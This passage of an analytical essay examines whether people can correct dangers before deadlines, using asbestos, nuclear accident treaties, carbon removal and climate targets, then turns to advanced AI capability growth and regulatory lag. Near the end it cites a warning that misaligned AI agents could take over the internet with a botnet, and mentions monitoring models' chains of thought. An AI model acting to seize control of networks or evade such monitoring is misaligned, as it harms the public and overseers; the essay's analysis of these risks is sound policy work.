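time to notice + time to agree + time to develop a remedy + time to deploy it < lead time.

*Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) expresses much the same condition as a ratio, τ/*T*, where τ is the reaction time to an alert and *T* is the time left to intervene. The paper says that people have lost control once this ratio exceeds 1. It is concerned with thresholds beyond which a change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, continues by itself. It estimates that cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero would take at least 30 years, and says that the time left to prevent tipping might already be close to zero.

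They then multiply the ratio by the probability of the harm, *p*, and the damage, *D*, to measure how serious an emergency is:

*E* = *p* × *D* × τ / *T*.

The ratio alone is more useful for planning, because *E* keeps growing as *T* approaches zero and so is highest for dangers that nobody can prevent any longer.

Crookes's wheat shortage is a convenient case for adding up the four times because he named a deadline. In 1898 he warned that he expected the shortage by 1931, a lead time of 33 years.

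| Step | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1898 to 1900, when Ostwald made his attempt | 2 |
| Agree | No treaty or law needed | 0 |
| Develop | 1900 to 1913, when the Oppau plant opened | 13 |
| Deploy | 1913 to about 1945, when mass use began | 32 |
| Total | 1898 to about 1945 | 47 |

By this count, synthetic fertiliser came 14 years too late for the shortage Crookes had predicted. The count is a little harsh, because farmers with plenty of wheat had no reason to hurry, and a real shortage would have raised wheat prices and fertiliser sales. But deployment still took more than twice as long as the invention that people remember.

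A step can also take no time, or people can finish it in advance. Canada didn't need to invent anything to save the northern cod, because the boats only had to stay in port. But agreeing to keep them there took six years, which was too long.

Planners who add up the most likely time for each step tend to be too optimistic. Suppose the lead time is 24 years and each of the four steps will most likely take five, which leaves four years to spare. If each step also has a one in five chance of taking ten years, a single slow step is enough to make the correction late. If the delays are independent, the chance that all four steps take five years is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the correction will probably be late. If one cause, such as a war, delayed either every step or none, the chance of being on time would be 80 per cent.

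### Three nuclear accidents

The time people need to agree is especially hard to forecast, because they can argue for decades and then settle the matter in weeks. Many hope they will agree sooner after a warning shot, a limited harm or demonstration that makes a larger future danger credible to those who must act. Three reactor accidents make a useful comparison because they happened in the same industry and under the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

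In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that campaigners have used to argue for controls on a technology, classes the harm as too small to measure. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, but no treaty followed. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says that American diplomats tried from 1981 to 1984 to interest other countries in a treaty on emergency help. Many governments thought it would intrude on their own affairs.

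Those governments were willing to accept voluntary guidelines. In February 1982 the IAEA's board asked for a group of experts to study the question, and their work led to two documents. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered help after an accident, and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings to neighbouring countries. The Soviet Union was one of the 19 countries that sent experts or observers to the meetings on warnings.

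On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The Soviet government did not notify the IAEA until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Diplomats then moved fast. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), its board decided on 21 May to have two treaties drafted, and experts from 62 countries wrote both between 21 July and 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The treaty on early notification took effect a month later, partly because it needed the consent of only three countries.

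The drafters could work so quickly because they already had the 1985 guidelines. Under those guidelines, countries should report a release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the treaty uses nearly the same words. Reports under both documents should also include the nature and time of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken. The response took more than four and a half years, counting from the board's request in February 1982.

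The two treaties deal with warnings and help after an accident, but contain nothing to make an accident less likely. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed compulsory safety standards with inspections, but the United States and many other members objected that these would infringe national sovereignty. France and Italy feared that even the duty to warn let a government decide for itself whether a release was significant enough to report. Five years after Chernobyl, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that international safety standards were still voluntary. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges countries to report on their reactors and answer one another's questions, but it has no penalties.

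After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, governments argued about compulsory standards again. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reports that the IAEA circulated several drafts of an action plan, each apparently weaker than the last. The version its board adopted that September made outside inspections voluntary. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reports that Canada told the meeting people would see the plan as "a timid response".

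Switzerland later proposed to amend the 1994 convention so that countries would have to design reactors to avoid long-lasting contamination of the surrounding land, and upgrade old reactors towards the same goal. It gave up in February 2015, and Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The declaration has had some use, since countries now report on its principles at the convention's review meetings, according to *Ten years on from Fukushima* (2021) by ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator.

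After Chernobyl in 1986, governments accepted binding rules on warnings but refused binding rules on reactor safety. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, they already had the rules on warnings, and they again refused binding rules on safety. Diplomats were asking for different things after each accident, so the new rules in 1986 don't show that Chernobyl was the more persuasive warning shot, though in Europe it probably was.

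Writing safety rules also takes more knowledge than promising to report accidents, which a government can do before anyone understands what causes them. John Ahearne, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said after Fukushima that it had taken several years of analysis to learn what could have prevented the two earlier accidents, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*.

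### Five proposed conditions

Researchers who compare these accidents with the ozone hole and Covid-19 have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests line up, and somebody has a solution ready. The three accidents fit these conditions roughly as follows.

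| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, after the first days | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Very little |
| Governments aligned | No | On warnings and aid, but not on safety standards | Not on binding standards |
| Solution ready | No, the guidelines came later | Yes, the guidelines | Partly, the Swiss text came in 2013 |
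| International result | Voluntary guidelines | Two treaties | Voluntary plan and declaration |

The IAEA existed throughout, so it can't explain why only Chernobyl led quickly to treaties, though drafting them would surely have taken longer without it. The row on governments fits best, but the reasoning is partly circular, because the main evidence that governments were willing to sign is that they signed.

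Three cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and three accidents cover at most three of them. The cases are also famous and hand-picked. Covid-19 fits the pattern badly, since it spread worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Some treaties also don't need a disaster. Governments agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases in 1959 and orbit free of nuclear weapons in 1967, when few of them had to give up anything they were already doing.

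The size of the harm is a poor guide to how people will respond. AI Impacts counts the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, among the events behind Europe's resistance to genetically modified food. It also lists the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The virus killed millions, whatever its origin, but by the end of 2023 AI Impacts could find no significant change in policy on risky virus research. Some events were also only weakly linked to the response. American utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before Three Mile Island, so the accident only reinforced an existing decline.

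The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on hundreds of interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- Problems: people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic.
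- Policies: specialists develop proposals and argue about whether they would work and what they would cost.
- Politics: elections, public mood and pressure groups change what leaders are willing to do.

A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. While leaders are still paying attention, someone has to connect the proposal with the problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

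The history of the 1986 treaties fits this pattern well. From 1981 to 1984 American diplomats had a proposal, but few governments felt they had a problem. The fallout from Chernobyl gave them one, and the Soviet leadership, having just announced a policy of greater openness, could hardly oppose a duty to warn neighbouring countries. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, acted as the policy entrepreneur. By contrast, the Swiss proposal came more than two years after Fukushima, when most governments had turned to other issues.

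Kingdon's model is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because nobody can be sure that a policy window is open until a law passes. But it does suggest that work on a remedy is more useful before the shock than after it, since a proposal that takes four years to write would miss a window that closes after one year.

### Acting early without feedback

The IAEA's experts could prepare because a smaller accident had already happened. It's harder to prepare for something that has never happened in any form. AI Impacts looked for people who had done so in its survey of prescient actions. One researcher scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

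| Criterion | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They could not learn along the way whether their effort was working | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | No solution to an older threat would do | 3 |
| Scientific concern | Most scientists did not share the worry | 2 |
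| Specificity | The solution was of little use for anything else | 2 |
| Severity | The threat was severe and of global importance | 2 |

The survey's benchmark was the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, who scored 7.24. The 20 cases averaged 5.6, and the best of them, efforts against antibiotic resistance, scored 7.11. Y2K scored 5.76.

Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split, and he expected it to make explosives possible. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts that the British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold results that could help Germany build a bomb. He and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to suggest that the United States look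 into such weapons itself.

Germany never built an atomic bomb, and historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed. Szilárd was right about the physics eleven years before the United States used the bomb in 1945. He feared the weapon, but his warnings helped start the American programme that built it. Before it was used, he petitioned against dropping it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

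The gap between 7.24 and 7.11 matters little because the estimates are so uncertain. The researcher gave a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80 per cent above the low one. Within those ranges, more than half the cases could have outscored Szilárd. Half an hour per case is also short enough for serious mistakes. For example, the survey dates the first penicillin-resistant bacteria more than twenty years after Alexander Fleming's warning of 1945, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942. Fleming was describing a problem that had already begun, and doctors had plenty of feedback on it.

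The finding about feedback seems more reliable because it holds across the cases. The cases averaged only 3.8 out of 10 for acting without feedback, and none scored above 7. Even preparations that seemed to allow no practice allowed some. New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who built a mountain fortress against invasion, could watch how weapons and tactics performed in other countries' wars.

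Rick Korzekwa, the survey's main author, suggests that feedback may be common in most situations, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect to get some too. He also suggests that AI may instead be unusual, because people might have only one chance to bring a very capable system under control, which would make the past cases a poor guide. The survey isn't enough to tell which is right, because it could only include efforts that somebody remembered, and people who prepared without feedback and failed may have left little trace.

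### Reversible harm and affordable substitutes

A missed deadline matters more when people cannot undo the harm. Nobody could remove asbestos fibres from a worker's lungs, whereas a firm could correct a wrong date on an invoice afterwards.

Delayed harm also makes the deadline for a correction earlier. If an illness appears *k* years after exposure, preventing cases in a given year means ending the exposure at least *k* years before. Mesothelioma typically appears thirty years or more after exposure to asbestos, so the last chance to prevent a typical case in 2020 came in 1990 or earlier, at least nine years before Britain's full asbestos ban.

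People may still be able to slow a harm after they have lost the chance to prevent it. Lenton and colleagues think the world may already be committed to about 10 metres of sea-level rise. That rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2 °C. A city can move inland much more easily over the longer period, so slowing the rise is still worthwhile when τ/*T* > 1.

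Corrections also come sooner when people have an alternative to what they are doing. Governments found it easier to phase out CFCs once chemical companies could sell something else. But a substitute is not enough if the companies that would have to switch profit more from the harmful product. Ethanol was an alternative to lead in petrol, but General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead and could not patent ethanol.

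### A checklist for a new danger

These questions cover the timing condition and the circumstances that seem to have helped or hindered past corrections. The answers can't be combined into a score, because one slow step can make the whole response late even if the others go well.

1. What exactly is the harm, and after what date could nobody prevent it? If the harm continues after its cause stops, how much earlier must people act?
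2. How long would it take to notice, agree, develop and deploy, and what happens to the total if one step takes twice as long as expected?
3. Which of these steps has somebody already finished?
4. Will the people who must act see convincing evidence before the deadline, and will they agree on the cause?
5. Which institution can bring them together, and who could block an agreement?
6. Do the people who would pay for the correction also suffer from the harm?
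7. Is there a substitute they can afford, and does anyone with influence profit from it?
8. Can people test the remedy on a smaller version of the danger, and can they recover if it fails?

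## Does expecting a rescue delay the work that would make it possible?

Climate policy can help answer this question because governments have openly included in their plans a technology that barely exists at scale. If they cut emissions less because they expected that technology to arrive, they lost lead time by relying on it. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence, which means that people delay or weaken action now because they expect a remedy later. It resembles the complacency that follows a near miss, except that people take comfort from something that hasn't happened yet.

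### Carbon removal and overshoot

Carbon dioxide removal means taking carbon dioxide (CO₂) out of the air and storing it durably. Planting a forest does this, as do several newer methods. In direct air capture, machines filter CO₂ from the air, and a company can then pump it underground. In bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), a power station burns wood or crops, which absorbed CO₂ as they grew, and traps the CO₂ before it leaves the chimney.

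*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) puts total removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5 per cent of emissions. Forests and soils account for nearly all of it. The newer methods together remove about 2 million tonnes a year, less than the world emits in half an hour.

Plans need carbon dioxide removal because warming depends roughly on all the CO₂ that people have ever emitted. Scientists can therefore calculate a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level. *Implications of states’ dependence on carbon dioxide removal* (Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025 for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. If emissions continue at about 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget will run out in early 2028.

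Most modelled pathways that end the century at 1.5 °C exceed the carbon budget and later remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air. The period above the temperature target is called overshoot. Removing the carbon dioxide later doesn't undo the damage from the extra heat, and a forest that stores the carbon can burn down and release it again.

### Five kinds of target

McLaren and Markusson of Lancaster University argued in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) that carbon removal was only the latest in a line of such promises. They divide the history of climate targets into five phases and match each with the technologies people were promising at the time.

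| Target | Main events | Technology promised | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power | Britain finished one more plant; little growth worldwide |
| Cut emissions by a percentage | Kyoto, 1997 | Cleaner fuels; carbon capture at fossil power stations | Gas often added to coal instead of replacing it; very little capture |
| Limit the concentration of CO₂ in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | BECCS | Almost none |
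| Stay within a carbon budget | Durban, 2011; Doha, 2012 | Removal to balance remaining emissions | Newer methods still tiny |
| Limit warming to 2 or 1.5 °C | Paris, 2015 | Removal to reverse an overshoot; reflecting sunlight back into space | Unproven at scale |

Carbon capture shows how the promise of a technology could delay emissions cuts. In the early 2000s, researchers added it to the economic models used to find the cheapest way to meet a climate target. In the models, fitting capture equipment to coal plants later looked cheaper than closing them, so emissions could fall more slowly at first. Companies built new fossil power stations that were "capture-ready" but had no capture equipment. Capture was at first a way to save money, but as emissions kept rising, most scenarios could no longer meet their targets without it.

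McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, partly blames discounting, the practice of giving future costs less weight than present ones. Suppose removing a tonne of CO₂ in 2070 will cost 200 dollars. A model that starts in 2020 and discounts at 5 per cent a year counts this as

200 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 17 dollars.

At 1 per cent a year, it counts as about 122 dollars. At the higher rate, a model that assumes the removal will work will put off any cut that costs more than 17 dollars today.

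### Did the promises cause the delay?

McLaren and Markusson claim that each promise "enabled a continued politics of prevarication" by making better options seem close. They don't claim anyone necessarily intended this, and they think scientists often made the promises in good faith.

McLaren and Markusson's evidence is mainly that promises and delays occurred together, which would also have happened if the delay had caused the promises. Cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular, so governments had reasons to delay it anyway. As they did, the targets became harder to meet. McLaren and Markusson themselves write that, with emissions still rising, later carbon removal was almost the only way to make the models meet the targets. They think promises and delay each encouraged the other. That seems likely, but their history can't show how strong either effect was, because there is no similar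 world without the promises to compare with ours. They also take their national examples mainly from Britain.

A 2020 briefing from Lancaster University claims research has shown that modelling assumptions about massive future removal "have already undermined the need and urgency" that policymakers felt. The history supports the weaker claim that the promises gave governments a respectable reason for a delay they were already inclined towards. The briefing adds that the same assumptions weakened support for developing removal itself. If so, expecting a rescue held back both the emission cuts and the rescue.

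Case studies can get closer to actual decisions. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces a set of European case studies. One examines Danish plans for biochar, a charcoal that farmers can mix into soil to store carbon. It found that biochar's large role in Danish climate policy let livestock-heavy farming continue, although biochar might never reach the necessary scale. But in 2024 Denmark agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030, in the same deal that set aside subsidies for biochar, so the promise of biochar didn't rule out other action. Markusson and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence is hard to isolate from other causes of delay in climate policy.

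In *Overshoot and recover?*, Bourban (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that believing carbon removal will be cheaply available can weaken emission cuts, even if the removal doesn't exist. Replacing a tonne of cuts with a tonne of removal also leaves more CO₂ in the air, because a tonne emitted raises the amount by more than a tonne removed lowers it. Bourban says it is too soon to say whether anyone can observe this substitution in practice. He cites a 2023 study by Alina Brad and Etienne Schneider, who found no clear-cut case in European Union policy of removal deterring emission cuts, though they thought the EU had already missed important chances to prevent this.

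Estimates of the size of the effect need particular care. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026), a paper on how people talk about removal, suggests that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5 °C. The range comes from two earlier studies. In one, McLaren (2020) deliberately looked at plausible worst cases, because nobody can take back a decision to emit now and remove later. In the other, Neil Grant and three colleagues at Imperial College London modelled a future in which removal keeps failing. Both are warnings about what could happen, and neither measured a delay that has already happened.

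### Insuring against failure

The Imperial College study, *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021), is more useful for deciding how much a planner should cut now if removal might fail. It began with the usual kind of model, which assumes from the start either that removal will be available or that it won't. If it is, the cheapest way to hold warming to about 1.75 °C is to cut emissions by about 30 per cent during the 2020s. If it isn't, emissions have to fall by about 70 per cent, to around 12 billion tonnes a year in 2030.

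In the new version of the model, removal is no longer certain. It becomes available after 2030 with probability *p*, and otherwise never does. Policy for the 2020s has to be set before the outcome is known, so the model calculates which policy has the lowest expected cost across both possibilities. Some runs also include risk aversion, which favors policies that avoid very expensive outcomes even if their expected cost is higher.

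Researchers explain in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021) that a 10 per cent chance that carbon removal would fail was enough to raise the recommended emissions cut from 30 to 70 per cent, about the same as if failure were certain.

Some rough arithmetic helps explain why. The carbon budget for 1.75 °C was 800 billion tonnes from 2018 to 2100. At 40 billion a year, people use 120 billion by the end of 2020. If emissions then fall in a straight line to 28 billion in 2030, people use another 340 billion, which leaves 340 billion for the rest of the century. If removal now fails, emissions have to continue in a straight line to zero in

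2 × 340 ÷ 28 ≈ 24 years,

or by about 2054, and that includes aircraft, steelworks and cement kilns. If emissions fall to 12 billion in 2030 instead, 420 billion tonnes are left, and the same sum gives 70 years. The early cuts buy 46 more years for the hardest part of the job.

The "twice as fast" result depends on the model's settings, though. With a 20 per cent chance that removal would fail, emissions in 2030 had to be 3 to 17 billion tonnes lower, depending on the temperature target and the attitude to risk. Grant and colleagues also used a discount rate of 5 per cent for these runs. At 1 per cent, their model cuts emissions by about half by 2030 even when removal is certain to work, so insuring against its failure would add less to the cuts.

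Planning without removal is also expensive. Meeting the target costs about 3 per cent of the world's income over the century without removal, compared with about 1 per cent with it. The cost without removal peaks at 5 to 6 per cent in the mid-2030s, and poorer households could bear much of that. So a planner with good reason to think removal would work might sensibly let it replace some cuts, but doing so becomes a mistake when the plan treats removal as certain despite doubts about it.

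The researchers also modelled planners who can't see far ahead. In one future, planners expect every decade that carbon removal will arrive in the next, and it never does. They exceed the carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes and the temperature target by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. In another, planners cut emissions as though removal will never come, then add it to those cuts when it does. They can remove as much as 700 to 800 billion tonnes more by 2100, which lowers warming by up to half a degree.

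These are recommendations from a model, and governments have not followed them. Global emissions were still growing when Edwards and colleagues published their assessment in June 2026, so the world hasn't even kept to the slower path that relies on removal.

### What 71 countries are counting on

The study by Stuart-Smith and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, examined how far governments' own plans depend on removal. The team started with the 70 countries that had submitted long-term climate strategies to the United Nations by May 2024, then left out six whose strategies were available only in Spanish. Using different documents, they added Brazil, Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia so that the review covered the fifteen largest emitters, and Estonia, Italy and Portugal because they had submitted long-term strategies to the European Commission. For each country they recorded its targets,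 the emissions it expected to have left at "net zero" (when removals balance emissions), and how it planned to remove them.

Sixteen countries said they would rely on BECCS, but only nine said how much. Twelve said they would rely on direct air capture, and five gave a figure. Twenty-one countries with net-zero targets gave no estimate of the emissions they would have left, so nobody can tell how much removal they need. Only ten had a target for removing more than they emit, although almost all the large emitters with net-zero targets were on course to exceed a fair share of the 1.5 °C budget. That last finding depends on the team's definition of a fair share, which divides the budget equally per person and counts emissions since 1990. The team calls the results illustrative.

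Some of the plans are very imprecise. In a single Canadian scenario, direct air capture in 2050 ranges from zero to 133 million tonnes. Australia's modelling counted on "further technology developments" to deal with 94 million tonnes a year. Even familiar methods can fall short of expectations. Finland expected its forests and other land to take up 22.7 million tonnes in 2035, but it cut this estimate to 2.8 million, partly because of a better method for counting emissions from drained peat.

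To test what would happen if carbon removal fell short, Stuart-Smith and colleagues took away a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the removal in 97 published pathways that end the century at 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. Every pathway returned below 1.5 °C by 2100 only when the removal was delivered in full. In about half of the pathways, removal at least quadruples by 2060, so if it stayed at its present level, about three-quarters of the planned amount would be missing.

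The study shows that governments are counting on removal. It can't show that they would otherwise cut emissions faster, because a government without that option might just have set a weaker target. Finland comes closest to openly showing a trade-off between removal and emission cuts. One of the two scenarios in its strategy uses BECCS, while the other doesn't and so needs "extremely stringent" emission cuts in every sector.

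### Do people relax when they hear of a remedy?

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that expecting a rescue causes delay. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental Research Letters*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay for emission cuts. Those who had first learned that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet paid for more cuts than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In a large online experiment, which Bourban cites, Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024) also found no sign that learning about such schemes weakens support for cutting emissions.

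Both experiments were about blocking sunlight, which frightens people more than carbon removal does. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017), in *Climatic Change*, tested how 984 American adults responded to reading about carbon removal. People who read about BECCS or direct air capture saw climate change as less of a threat, which in turn slightly lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about planting trees did not have this indirect effect.

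So whether a remedy reassures people may matter more than whether they know about it, and a frightening remedy may even spur them to act. This is weak evidence about governments, though, because the volunteers had no election to win or power station to keep open, whereas McLaren and Markusson are concerned with ministers and companies that gain from delay. A finance minister can use a model's cheaper pathway as a reason to wait without feeling reassured by it.

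### Solar panels and batteries

McLaren and Markusson's list of promises also leaves out the most successful ones, which makes the history look more like a series of excuses. In the 1990s solar electricity cost many times more than electricity from coal, and anyone who planned around cheap solar power was counting on a technology that wasn't ready. Solar has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world. Lithium-ion batteries cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010.

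People bought both technologies in large numbers before they were cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded production enormously. Phone and laptop makers bought lithium-ion batteries long before car makers did. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is down to

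0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of where it started. A government that waits for prices to fall contributes nothing to those doublings, and if every government waits, they don't happen.

Solar panels also cut emissions as soon as they are switched on, so buying them early both developed the future remedy and addressed the present problem. Direct air capture lacks this advantage. A company that runs the machines usually has little to sell except the removal itself, so it depends on customers who volunteer to pay or on governments that require it.

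Edwards and colleagues compare how fast the newer removal methods need to grow with how fast other technologies have grown. To limit warming to 1.5 °C, these methods would have to remove about 70 million tonnes a year by 2030, 360 million by 2035 and 3.5 billion by 2050. They have been growing by about 40 per cent a year, about as fast as solar power. At that rate, removal would rise from 2 million tonnes in 2025 to only about 11 million in 2030 and 58 million in 2035. If the methods grew as ammonia production did in the 25 years after the Oppau plant opened, they would remove about 2.2 billion tonnes in 2050. Growth like that of electric cars would be fast enough, so success is possible, but in recent years companies have built only a fifth of the removal capacity they planned.

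### Paying for a remedy and counting on it

Suppose two governments each spend a billion pounds on direct air capture. The first keeps its emissions target for 2030. The second loosens its target by the amount it expects the machines to remove in 2050. If the machines work, both governments have helped to develop them. If they fail, both have lost the money, but the second has also added extra emissions to the air. A simple way to tell which kind of plan a government has is to leave out the future carbon removal and see whether this decade's targets are still sufficient.

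Planning for no removal at all would also be a mistake. Some emissions, such as those from farming and aviation, will be very hard to eliminate, and as long as any CO₂ emissions continue, stopping temperatures from rising will require removing CO₂. Every scenario that reaches net zero includes more removal than today, according to Edwards and colleagues, though emission cuts account for at least 80 per cent of the mitigation in the cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris targets.

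Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ambitious co-scaling of carbon dioxide removal and decarbonization delivers better climate outcomes* that plans designed to avoid relying on removal can discourage investment in it. If emission cuts then fall short, the technology won't be ready when people need it. They model a pathway that expands both removal and emission cuts quickly, and conclude that it does better than putting one first. The model assumes that neither effort weakens the other, but people worried about deterrence doubt that governments will keep the two apart.

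Funding for carbon removal is already fragile. Microsoft has bought 82 per cent of the credits from the newer methods and has recently adjusted the pace of its purchases, and the United States has been dismantling climate policies that supported the industry. WRI's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* argues that lasting demand will have to come from government policy. Expecting removal has evidently been much easier than paying for it, since companies have announced plans that add up to more than 5 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050.

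There are practical ways to fund a future remedy without reducing present work. Carbon Gap's *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (2023) recommends that governments plan with conservative assumptions about carbon removal and set short-term targets for emission cuts. The group, which campaigns for removal, wants deployment to start immediately so that the methods are more likely to reach the scale needed by mid-century. It also proposes a "like-for-like" rule, under which only permanent storage can cancel out emissions from fossil fuels. A company could not justify burning oil by planting trees that may die in a drought.

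Grant and colleagues and *Beyond ‘doing both’* favour separate targets for emission cuts and removal, so that nobody can use a promise about one to hide a shortfall in the other. Sweden has gone some way towards this. Its target for 2045 requires emissions within the country to fall at least 85 per cent below their 1990 level. Removal and other supplementary measures, such as paying for cuts abroad, may cover only the rest. If all those measures failed, Sweden would still be emitting up to 15 per cent of its 1990 level, but it would have made the other cuts.

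## Do the conditions for timely correction hold for advanced AI?

Climate planners can work from a carbon budget, but nobody can make a similar calculation for advanced AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer correct a serious failure, or when a company will build such a system. The response time is easier to estimate because it depends on people and institutions with a long record. The events of 2026 also provide evidence on the other conditions that helped or hindered past corrections: visible signals, feedback, reversible harm, institutions, incentives and ready remedies.

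### Task lengths and the Illinois audits

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

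From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but METR found that since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) later gave a doubling time of about four months.

Laws take longer to come into effect. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring audits of advanced AI developers, and the audits start in 2028. If task length doubles every four months, the roughly 18 months in between span 4.5 doublings, and

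2^4.5 ≈ 23.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | What 16 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6 times | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 360 hours |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71 times | 1,140 hours |

The table starts from 16 hours because METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026, so the measure can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed since then. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and a system that fails half the time still needs somebody to check it. Being able to handle tasks 23 times as long doesn't make a system 23 times as dangerous.

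Illinois was not slow by historical standards. Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust 33 years after its factory inspectors first warned about asbestos. The audits will presumably examine whatever systems companies have in 2028, so the law won't be out of date when it starts. But it can't help with a failure before then.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a badly aligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, before the first Illinois audit. The estimate is one executive's worry, and no measurement directly supports it, but it shows how a period that seems long enough to deal with a computer virus can be too short for a state law.

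The federal government is not much quicker. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double by about the time the report is due. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

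AI may also be speeding up its own development. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Recent doubling times may already include some of this effect, so halving them to account for it would be wrong.

### What people at OpenAI saw in May

Trouble with AI should be easier to spot than the harm from asbestos, which made workers ill decades after they breathed in the fibres. AI systems leave written records within seconds, and many models also write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they act. In 2026 some people at OpenAI spotted trouble, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

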